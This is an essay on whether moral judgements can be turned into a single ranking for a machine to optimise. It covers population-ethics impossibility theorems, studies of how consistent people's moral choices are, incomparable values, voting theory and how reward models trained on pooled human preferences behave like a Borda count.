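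Proposed rankings do fail in one of these ways. The figures here are invented, but Arrhenius describes the same failures.

| Rule for scoring a population | A comparison it gets wrong | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare | 1,001 people at 1 beat ten people at 100 | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Take the average | If one person lives at 100, adding one person at −1 beats adding two at 1 | Sadistic Conclusion |
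| Subtract 10 from each person's welfare, then add up | Adding ten people at −20 beats adding 100 people at 5 | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Count the best life in full, the next at a half, the next at a quarter, and so on | Two people at 26 and 10 beat two people at 20 | Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| Look only at the worst-off person | A million and one people at 1 beat a million at 100 and one at −1 | Breaks Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |

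Compromises between these rules also have problems like these. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a formula that works like adding up for small populations and like averaging for large ones. With one setting of the formula, a world with one person at 100 scores about 94 if someone at −1 joins it and about 92 if two people at 1 do, so the formula ranks adding the person at −1 higher. Eckersley considers mixing the total and the average with fixed weights. If a designer sets the weights so that the two count equally for eight billion people, and the population then grows a thousandfold, the total counts a thousand times as much as the average and the mix works almost like adding up.

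Eckersley's informal summary of the 2000 theorem overstates two of the conclusions. In his version of the Sadistic Conclusion, adding a small number of "horribly tortured people" is better than adding a large number of people with lives worth living. The theorem doesn't guarantee a case that bad, because adding a single person with welfare −1 is enough. He also lists a conclusion that every equal population of two or more is worse than some unequal, less happy one, but Arrhenius proved only that this happens at least once. So the theorem proves that a complete ranking must get at least one comparison wrong by these standards, though the mistake could be mild.

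### Learning the ranking from people

Eckersley argues that training a network on people's judgements, instead of writing a formula, doesn't avoid the problem. If the network's output is a total ordering, the theorems apply to it at every stage of training, because they concern the ranking itself, however it was produced. Human supervisors can't resolve the conflict either, because their pairwise comparisons of options will express the same conflicting principles.

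Suppose researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to people's answers on only the four comparisons in the cycle of the simple theorem, and 90% answer each as its condition requires. Every population then wins as often as it loses, so the model gives all four the same score. It scores 1,010 people at 3 no higher than the same number at 2, even though 90% of people gave the obvious answer that 3 is better.

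With a more varied set of questions, the model would probably learn that it is better for everyone to be better off. It would then have to break one of the other conditions. Which one it breaks depends on the questions its designers happened to ask and on how strongly people agreed, so it might break a condition that nobody had decided to give up.

Eckersley's argument is sound for systems that produce a total ordering. A system that judges each pair separately, without scores, could reproduce all four answers, but its preferences would form a cycle. Eckersley proposes making the machine's objective uncertain or incomplete.

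### Are today's choices too small to matter?

No current AI system chooses between ten excellent lives and ten million poor ones, but Eckersley argues that the same conflicts already arise in decisions by bureaucracies and the software that advises them. He adds that people who give feedback to a machine often miss important principles, and may approve a series of small decisions that together lead to a bad outcome.

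He doesn't work through an example, but a health service that ranks fertility treatment against hip replacements is comparing populations of different sizes. The problem can also arise when the population size is fixed. Suppose curing ten people of a serious illness is better than curing one person of a slightly more serious one, and curing a hundred people of a slightly milder illness is better still. If this holds at every step, curing a huge number of headaches eventually outweighs saving a life, much as enough tooth caps could outweigh an operation under Oregon's formula.

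This chain relies on what Arrhenius calls Quantity, the principle that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for any slight loss in quality. The chain applies it to illnesses instead of whole lives. Quantity is easier to reject than the four conditions above, so the medical example is a weaker result than the theorem. But the example suggests that the small scale of today's decisions does not by itself avoid the problem.

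### Giving up one of the principles

A designer who wants a total ordering has to drop at least one condition. Hardly anyone wants to drop Egalitarian Dominance, which is a condition of all six of Arrhenius's theorems as Thomas reconstructs them.

Late in life, Parfit challenged Inequality Aversion. In his example, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 in welfare while the others rise from 95 to 99. He suggested that the two worlds might be only "imprecisely equally good", just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Imprecise equality isn't transitive, so a chain of such steps doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit admitted that his suggestion was implausible for such a small loss, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

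Arrhenius objects that there may be no clash of values to cause the imprecision, since the badly off gain more than the best off lose and the total also rises. Parfit thought that large, poor populations lack the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship. But a person could have sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering, and that life would contain the best things yet be barely worth living. In any case, a ranking with imprecise equality is not a total ordering.

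Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which means dropping Quality. This resolves the conflict in the simple theorem, because adding up everyone's welfare satisfies the other three conditions. Eckersley cites Michael Huemer, who argues that intuition is a poor guide to very large numbers. In the 2021 joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, mostly philosophers and economists, held that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main goal of research. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022), two of them, Budolfson and Spears, also question whether the conclusion matters for public policy.

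The joint statement makes it harder to treat Quality as a fixed requirement, since experts on the problem don't insist on it. But accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't get around the later theorems. For one of these, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces Quality with a condition that rules out something worse, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that a population of people in terrible suffering, together with enough lives barely worth living, can be better than a population of excellent lives. Adding up welfare has this consequence too. A million people at −100 and 300 million at 1 have a total welfare of 200 million, while a million people at 100 have only 100 million.

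The other conditions are also weaker than in earlier theorems. One requires only that adding some number of very bad lives would be at least as bad as adding any number of lives worth living. Thomas found a mistake in the proof but repaired it by using a slightly different version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which he considers nearly as repugnant.

The 2000 theorem requires a complete ranking, but the 2011 theorem also applies to rankings that leave some pairs uncompared. Giving up transitivity doesn't help much either. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, points out that in a cycle every option is worse than some other option. If it is wrong to choose an option when a better one is available, then every choice is wrong.

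Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible at present to build any of these sacrifices into a machine, because experts are uncertain and there is no political agreement. This is a good reason for a designer not to make the choice alone. But it can't justify using a total ordering that nobody has examined, because such an ordering still includes one of the sacrifices.

### How widely people share these intuitions

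The theorems matter less for matching human intuitions if few people hold the principles. Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), asked members of the public about imaginary populations. On average, people thought it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one, which fits the first step of the mere addition paradox. They also cared about both total and average happiness. When the two conflicted, their preferences fell somewhere in between, so they followed neither measure alone.

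Other answers fit the philosophers' principles less well. People preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world as long as this raised average welfare, whereas Arrhenius regards it as uncontroversial that adding people with negative welfare makes a population worse. When the researchers asked people to reflect instead of relying on their first reaction, their preferences moved towards ranking populations by total welfare, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

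These results give some support to people who doubt that Quality is a firm intuition. They don't show how many individuals hold all four conditions of the simple theorem, because an average can combine quite different views. They also suggest that a machine built to match the public's first reactions would sometimes break principles that philosophers treat as obvious, even where no theorem makes this unavoidable.

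### What the theorems leave open

Arrhenius concludes from his 2011 theorem that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that there may be no justifiable moral theory. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* that such theorems support neither scepticism about moral intuitions nor the view that there are no objective moral facts. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the theorems limit total orderings in the same way whoever is right.

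Each theorem also applies only to a particular list of principles about welfare, and most of the lists include comparisons between populations of different sizes. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise between other goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and researchers have already proved some impossibility results about fairness in risk scores. He suggests that there are more theorems about welfare mainly because people have studied it mathematically for over a century.

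The proofs also assume that populations can be of any size. If a machine adds up welfare but ranks only populations of up to ten billion, it ranks ten billion people at 100 above every population at 1, so its ranking satisfies Quality. This is mostly a technicality, since the machine would still rank 1,001 people at 1 above ten people at 100. But it shows that a ranking's faults depend on the options it covers.

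The principles may not conflict in a narrow enough domain, such as the rescue boat choosing among four roofs. The same people will have existed whichever roof the boat reaches, and no choice makes all of them better off, so the designers' ranking breaks none of Arrhenius's conditions. The designers could still be wrong to treat the man and the woman as equal, or to put the dog last, but no theorem rules out a better order.

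## Are one person's moral judgements consistent enough to form a ranking?

The impossibility theorems are about general principles, but a machine that learns from people usually learns from their judgements about particular cases. If one person's judgements form a ranking, the machine can at least copy that person's ranking. The best evidence that such judgements do form a ranking comes from an experiment about war.

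### Ending a war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) asked participants to consider a war that country A is certain to win. If A fights only the enemy army, 6 million soldiers will die. If A bombs and kills 4 million civilians, the war will end at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose an option in between, with every four civilian deaths saving about six soldiers. Participants said which outcome felt morally right.

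The researchers varied the numbers to make 21 versions, then looked for contradictions in each person's answers. These two invented wars show what a contradiction looks like:

| | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| First war | spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers | save 6 million soldiers |
| Second war | spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers | save 5 million soldiers |

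Suppose someone spares the civilians in the first war but not in the second. They give up 3 million soldiers to save 1 million civilians, then refuse to give up 1 million soldiers to save the same number of civilians. No ranking that prefers more survivors to fewer allows both choices. The first choice ranks saving 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers above saving 5 million soldiers, because it treats the former as at least as good as saving 6 million soldiers. The second choice implies the opposite order.

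Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that X is at least as good as Y, no choice of theirs may show that Y is better than X. Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more lives are always better will obey the axiom. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse for straight-line trade-offs like these. If a person's choices obey the axiom, some utility function would produce all of them. Economists can therefore test whether a person's choices fit a utility function without asking the person to score the options.

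The 1,745 participants, all American adults, answered the 21 versions twice. In the baseline condition, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other condition, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. A set of 21 answers can contain up to 152 violations of the axiom.

| Who answered (baseline condition) | Share with no violations | Median violations |
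|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose at least one compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people who are consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated people whose answers come from different participants | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated people who answer at random | about 0% | 61 |

The second row is the most informative. The 367 participants who gave the same extreme answer all 42 times, either sparing every civilian or saving every soldier, could not have violated the axiom. Participants who compromised had many chances to violate it, but most never did.

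Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the average answers. With its exponents rounded, it is

$$v = \sqrt{w\,c} + \sqrt{(1-w)\,s}$$

where $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved and $w$ is the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 in the baseline condition, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the war with 6 million soldiers at risk, this function would spare about 2.0, 1.6 and 2.9 million civilians respectively. The change is not a contradiction, since it is reasonable to care whether soldiers volunteered. But a machine that ranked only the numbers of deaths would be copying three different rankings as if they were one.

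The researchers conclude that the mind has a system for weighing moral values against each other. They argued mainly against the psychologist Joshua Greene, who explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm against doing harm and slower reasoning about consequences. Greene responded that his theory allows for compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theory can't explain compromises that obey the axiom. The answers are consistent whichever side is right about their cause.

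Two limits of the experiment matter more for a machine. The session lasted about fifteen minutes, so it can't show whether people would use the same ranking a week later. Participants also had to choose an outcome every time, so they couldn't answer that two outcomes were too hard to compare.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, these pairs appeared twice per session, and the analysis included the 52 of 82 participants who had answered at least half the questions.

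Three of the six pairs were easy: over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and individuals hardly ever changed their minds. In one of the three hard pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one such dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. About 63% of answers favoured A.

On the hard pairs, people gave their own more common answer between 86% and 88% of the time. This measure can't go below 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. A designer who asks a hard question once will get the person's less common answer about one time in seven. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

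Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer when they gave their less common answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), and they used the undo button less than 2% of the time. The changes were most frequent on close calls. When the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each person's answers, people were more stable on the hard pairs where the two patients' scores were further apart (the rank correlation was 0.54). Someone with a fixed ranking and a little randomness in their answers would show this pattern too. But a program most needs the answers on close calls to learn where a person's preferences switch from one patient to the other.

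A further analysis suggests that the changes may not be entirely random. The researchers trained a separate program on each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Programs trained on two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while programs trained on different people agreed on 73%. One person's judgements in two sessions therefore seem only slightly more alike than the judgements of two different people.

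This comparison is a bit unfair to the participants, because the programs for different people learned from all of each person's sessions, so they had far more data and should have been less noisy. Even with a fixed rule in place of the participants, programs trained on different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. But the participants' 80% is still clearly lower, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions.

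Interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) offered people five descriptions of how they might choose between kidney patients. These included going with their gut, choosing the option they would regret least, following if-then rules and adding up weights for each feature. Adding up weights always produces a ranking, but if-then rules can produce cycles, as the example of the refused drug showed.

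Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is good enough where the answer is clear, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. Their samples were small and mostly from the United States, and the participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be more consistent.

### Preferring to toss a coin

Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may think that neither patient should come first. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 62 people the option of tossing a coin for the kidney and made another 60 people choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs. The first group chose the coin 30% of the time. (The authors of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) have since offered language models the same option.)

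On one question, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin. In the other group, where people had to choose a patient, 54 of the 60 picked the more popular one. Only about 38 would have done so if the people who would choose a coin had no preference and split evenly when forced to choose. Most people apparently leaned towards one patient but thought the difference too small to decide who should get the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues report the same pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four.

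A forced choice hides this. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 54-to-6 split gives odds of 9 to 1 and a score gap of 2.2, as if people had a strong preference.

A total ordering may fail to match a person's judgements even if it counts every choice to toss a coin as a tie. In a total ordering, if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. But a person might toss a coin between patients who have one and two drinks a day, between two and three, and so on up to five, and still choose the patient who has one drink over the patient who has five. The ordering would have to rank those two patients as tied.

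In a second study, 132 people could toss a coin to decide any of 40 random pairs of patients, and 106 did so at least once. The researchers compared five explanations of when those 106 people would toss a coin. All five give each patient a score based on age, drinking and number of dependents.

| When the person tosses a coin | Share of people this fitted best |
|---|---|
| The two scores are close | 27% |
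| Both scores are high | 21% |
| The scores are far apart | 10% |
| Both scores are low | 8% |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0% |

A neural network with no built-in theory of indecision was the best fit for another 28% of people, and simple baseline models fitted the rest. So a coin toss doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. For about a fifth of these people, it may mean that both patients have a strong claim, even if one claim is stronger.

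These percentages are rough because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person. They were surprised that anyone would toss a coin when the scores were far apart. All five explanations assume that people have an underlying score for each patient, so a good fit can't show that those scores exist.

### Small improvements

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that some pairs of options have no complete ranking, however carefully a person thinks about them. In the earlier example, suppose someone judges that two more people learning to read is neither better nor worse than two more people reaching the age of sixty. Giving the two new readers a free dictionary improves the first option slightly, but it hardly makes that option better than the second.

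If the original options had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better of the two. Writing $R$ for reading, $R^+$ for reading with a dictionary and $S$ for reaching sixty:

$$R^+ > R \ \text{ and } \ R = S \quad \text{together imply} \quad R^+ > S$$

The person denies that $R^+$ is better than $S$, so $R$ and $S$ can't be equally good. Neither is better either, so completeness fails.

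According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang distinguishes them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. They are then "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal that a total ordering cannot represent.

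The philosopher John Broome replies that such cases are just vague. There may be no definite answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and "better than" may be vague in the same way. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the reading option is better, so the argument's first step (that neither option is better) isn't true.

In Broome's argument, the readers' option eventually becomes better than the other if they get enough extras. Shortly before that point, it is clearly not worse, but it is unclear whether it is better. Broome holds that an option in this position is better, because it has the stronger claim to being so. But then there could be no unclear cases at the edge of a region where options are truly incomparable. Since there do seem to be unclear cases, Broome concludes that the whole region is vague. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle that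 an option in this position must be better.

Others say that one option is better, or the two are equal, and people don't know which. If so, a complete ranking exists, but the person can't report it. If Broome is right, many complete rankings fit what the person means by "better", and their judgements don't pick out one of them. In either case, a machine that asks people for their judgements won't get a complete ranking. Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. That would give people a reason to complete their rankings, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

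### Saving one child or two

A complete ranking can also fail to separate right actions from wrong ones. In an example the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017, a building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child or save both, and will lose both arms in either rescue.

Saving both children is better than saving one, and saving one is better than doing nothing. It seems permissible to do nothing, because a rescue would mean the large sacrifice of losing both arms. But it seems wrong to save only one child when saving the other would require no further sacrifice. The forbidden option is therefore in the middle of the ranking. A machine that permits only the best option would forbid doing nothing, and one that permits everything above a cut-off can't permit doing nothing without also permitting the rescue of only one child.

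Moving "save one" to the bottom of the ranking doesn't produce a consistent ranking. If the second child were out of reach, saving one would be heroic, and both saving one and doing nothing would be permissible. If the permitted options are those at the top of the ranking, "save one" has to tie with "do nothing" when those are the only two options, but rank below it when saving both is also possible.

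Horton argues that the two verdicts together implausibly imply that someone who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither. Horton's answer is that a person willing to lose their arms for one child ought to save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing*, keeps both verdicts and adds that saving one child, though wrong, is conditionally permissible, given that the person isn't going to save both.

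Other philosophers conclude that one ranking isn't enough. Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, which is about good deeds that go beyond duty, argues that what makes an act right must have several dimensions. *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* likewise finds that a logic built on one transitive ranking of permissible outcomes is too restrictive for puzzles of this kind.

Two rankings can handle Horton's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism, which forbids an act only if some alternative beats it on two rankings at once. One ranks outcomes by how good they are for other people, and the other by how good they are for everyone, with the agent's own interests counting ten times. Suppose a child's life is worth 100 and the bystander's arms are worth 30:

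| Option | Good for others | Good for everyone, agent counted tenfold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save both | 200 | −100 | permitted |
| Save one | 100 | −200 | forbidden |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | permitted |

Saving both children beats saving one in both columns, but in the second column no option beats doing nothing. Without the first row, saving one child correctly becomes permissible. However, the factor of ten is arbitrary, and a designer would have to choose it.

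### Rewriting moral views as rankings

Some philosophers think that a single ranking can represent any plausible moral view if its designer includes enough considerations. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by treating whatever makes an act wrong, according to the view, as something that makes the outcome worse. If breaking promises is wrong, then a world in which someone has broken a promise ranks lower for that reason. James Dreier had described the same strategy in 1993 and later claimed that every plausible moral view can be matched by a ranking of outcomes that agrees with it about every act. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) says that, assuming people can rewrite their views this way, a more important question is whether they should.

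The rewriting sometimes needs a separate ranking for each person. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Defenders of the rewriting say that Abe should rank outcomes from his own point of view, where breaking one promise himself is worse than two other people breaking theirs.

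Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved exactly which moral views one complete ranking of outcomes can represent, if the permitted acts are those with the best outcomes. The view has to meet three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** the same options are permissible for everyone who faces them.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if X is permissible and Y is wrong in one choice, then Y is wrong in every choice that includes X.

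The last two conditions rule out cycles. Suppose A is permissible when the only alternative is B, and B is permissible when the only alternative is C, but A is wrong when the only alternative is C. In a choice between all three, Dominance makes A wrong because C is available. If B were permissible in that choice, Dominance would also make A wrong when the only alternative is B, which contradicts the first assumption. So B is wrong too. The same reasoning applied to B and C makes C wrong, which creates a dilemma because no option is permissible.

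Some familiar views fail these conditions. Abe's view isn't agent-neutral, because under it, Bert should put his own promise first. A view that absolutely forbids several things creates a dilemma whenever a person can't avoid all of them.

Brown illustrates a failure of Dominance with a rule that permits any option with at least 80% as much total wellbeing as the best one. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 80 and 100 are both permissible. Dominance fails in the same way in Horton's case, because doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong when there are three options, but both are permissible when there are two.

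These limits don't all matter equally for a machine. A designer writing a ranking for one machine can ignore agent neutrality, because the ranking only has to represent what that machine should do. Dreier dismisses as implausible any view that leads to dilemmas, and a machine in a dilemma has to do something anyway. Dominance is harder to avoid, because a machine will face the same action alongside different alternatives.

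A designer can avoid this problem by including the alternatives in the description of each option, so that "saving one child when both were within reach" and "saving one child when only one was" are separate items in the ranking. Brown objects that many different rankings would then represent the same view, so none of them could be singled out as the correct measure of goodness. This objection matters less in practice, because a designer needs only one ranking that works. But the designer has to know the right verdicts before ordering the items, and there are many of them. Ten possible actions can form 1,023 different sets of options, which makes 5,120 combinations of an action and its alternatives to rank.

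## What is lost when many people's judgements are merged into one ranking?

Even if every person's moral judgements formed a perfect ranking, a machine serving many people would still have to merge those rankings into one. Voting theorists have studied this problem for centuries, and their results also apply to machines that learn from pooled answers.

### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose three doctors each rank the same three patients for one kidney.

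| | Strongest claim | Middle | Weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | A | B | C |
| Dr Brook | B | C | A |
| Dr Chen | C | A | B |

Suppose three doctors, Adams, Brook and Chen, each rank patients A, B and C for a kidney. Adams and Chen put A above B, Adams and Brook put B above C, and Brook and Chen put C above A. Each doctor's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever patient gets the kidney, there is another patient whom two of the three doctors ranked higher.

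*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and it is now named after him.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to merge rankings, so a cleverer rule might avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule has some fault of this sort. In the modern form of his theorem, there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and each person has a total ordering of the options. No rule for merging these orderings meets all four conditions:

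| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces a total ordering whatever rankings people hold. |
| Pareto | If everyone puts A above B, the merged ranking does too. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The merged order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. |
| No dictator | There is no one person whose every strict preference appears in the merged ranking regardless of what others think. |

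Majority voting fails only the first condition, because rankings like the three doctors' produce a cycle. Most rules that always produce a ranking violate independence instead.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. A rule that also uses how much each person stands to gain or lose can rank the options by adding up those amounts. But the rule must then compare one person's gain with another's, as the Andersons' program for adding up pleasure did.

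### When voting rules disagree

Suppose three people rank the patients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. By majority, A beats both B and C by three to two, so A should get the kidney.

The Borda count, another common rule, gives points for each place in a person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Both results are defensible, because most people prefer A to B, but two people put A last and nobody puts B last.

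The Borda count violates independence here. If C drops out, each first place earns one point, and A beats B by three points to two. C's presence therefore determined who got the kidney, even though C had no chance of winning and nobody changed their mind about A and B.

### Preference learning as a points count

Most designers who train a model on pooled comparisons use a voting rule without choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited answers spread evenly over all pairs, and scores that can take any value.

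This is because a person's points for an option equal the number of other options they prefer it to. If the five people above answer every pair, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. The Bradley–Terry model gives higher scores to options with more wins, so it scores B at 1.55, A at 1.24 and C at 0. It predicts that 42% of people choose A over B, but 60% actually do. Nobody here has overlooked anything, unlike in Xing's example, where a similar reversal happened because people overlooked A's advantages.

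The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the model learns to give the information a low score. Suppose including it lowers welfare by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by fifty units for the other 20%. The average gain is 9.2 units per user, but users still prefer leaving the information out by 80 to 20.

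The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

People also have a reason to misreport their preferences under a Borda count. In the five-person example, the three who favour A could pretend to rank B last. A would then get 6 points, C 5 and B 4, so A would win.

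A model can also merge judgements made by different standards. In a data set from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Training data | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
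|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that neither group of ratings supports. It can give a harmful reply a high score for being helpful, even though the raters who judged harmlessness would have rejected it.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) checked preference learning against two basic principles of voting theory. The first, Pareto optimality, is the Pareto condition in Arrow's theorem. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and the scoring method can represent that ranking, the method should produce it.

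The five-person example already breaks majority consistency, because the majorities rank A above B above C and the model puts B first. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but this holds only if the program can give each option any score. In practice, it has to calculate scores from the options' features. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry model breaks both majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

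In an invented example, a town has four plans for a storm shelter. Sixty percent of residents want as many beds as possible reserved for children, and the other forty percent want as few as possible. Everyone also wants spare blankets, but blankets affect their choice only between plans that reserve the same number of beds.

| Plan | Beds reserved for children | Spare blankets | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
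| W | 3 | 100 | 0.507 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.282 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | −0.003 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every resident prefers Y to Z, but the best-fitting weights rank Z above Y. W beats X by 60 to 40, and X beats Z by the same margin. W has two more reserved beds than X, and X has only one more than Z, so a weight on beds alone would predict a bigger win for W over X than for X over Z. The program accounts for the equal margins by giving blankets a negative weight. The comparison between Y and Z could show that people like blankets, but Y has only one more blanket than Z, so that comparison hardly affects the fit.

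A single blanket doesn't matter much, but the negative weight does, because a machine that used these weights to design new plans would throw all the blankets away.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Ge and colleagues' proof also uses a pair of almost identical options. The result doesn't cover a network that changes its features as it learns, so it is a reason for caution about reward models but doesn't prove that they all fail. The fault is also avoidable, since Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both principles. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that breaks them less often than the Bradley–Terry model does.

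### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to collect moral judgements for a machine is the Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The program varied nine factors: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

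The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people were weaker.

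The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young is much weaker than elsewhere, and so is its preference for high status.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America and some countries with French influence. It has a weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and for fit people.

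People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to spare the larger group, and people in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare those of high status. A single worldwide ranking would hide these differences. It would also give the most weight to the countries with the most participants, unless its designers corrected for that.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The dilemmas were also unrealistic, since they left no uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die. Even so, the researchers were fairly optimistic about agreement, because large regions of the world had broadly similar preferences.

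### Averaging 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the website's data into a rule a car could apply in a fraction of a second. They meant it only for cases where the car can't avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle what to do.

They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people and described each outcome with 23 features, such as the number of each type of character. For each person $i$, they fitted a list of weights $\beta_i$, one per feature, so that the person's probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $z$ was

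$$P_i(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

This is a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has the same spread. They then averaged everyone's weights:

$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

The car multiplies each feature of an outcome by that feature's average weight, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest score. These scores give a total ordering of all possible crashes.

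The researchers proved that, in a model of this form, most common voting rules pick the same winner, and that removing a losing outcome can't change the winner under the Borda count. The averaging removes the conflict in the five-person example before any vote takes place, so these results don't resolve it. The averaged model has one score per outcome and treats all disagreement as random variation around that score. The people behind the average may still disagree in ways that form a cycle.

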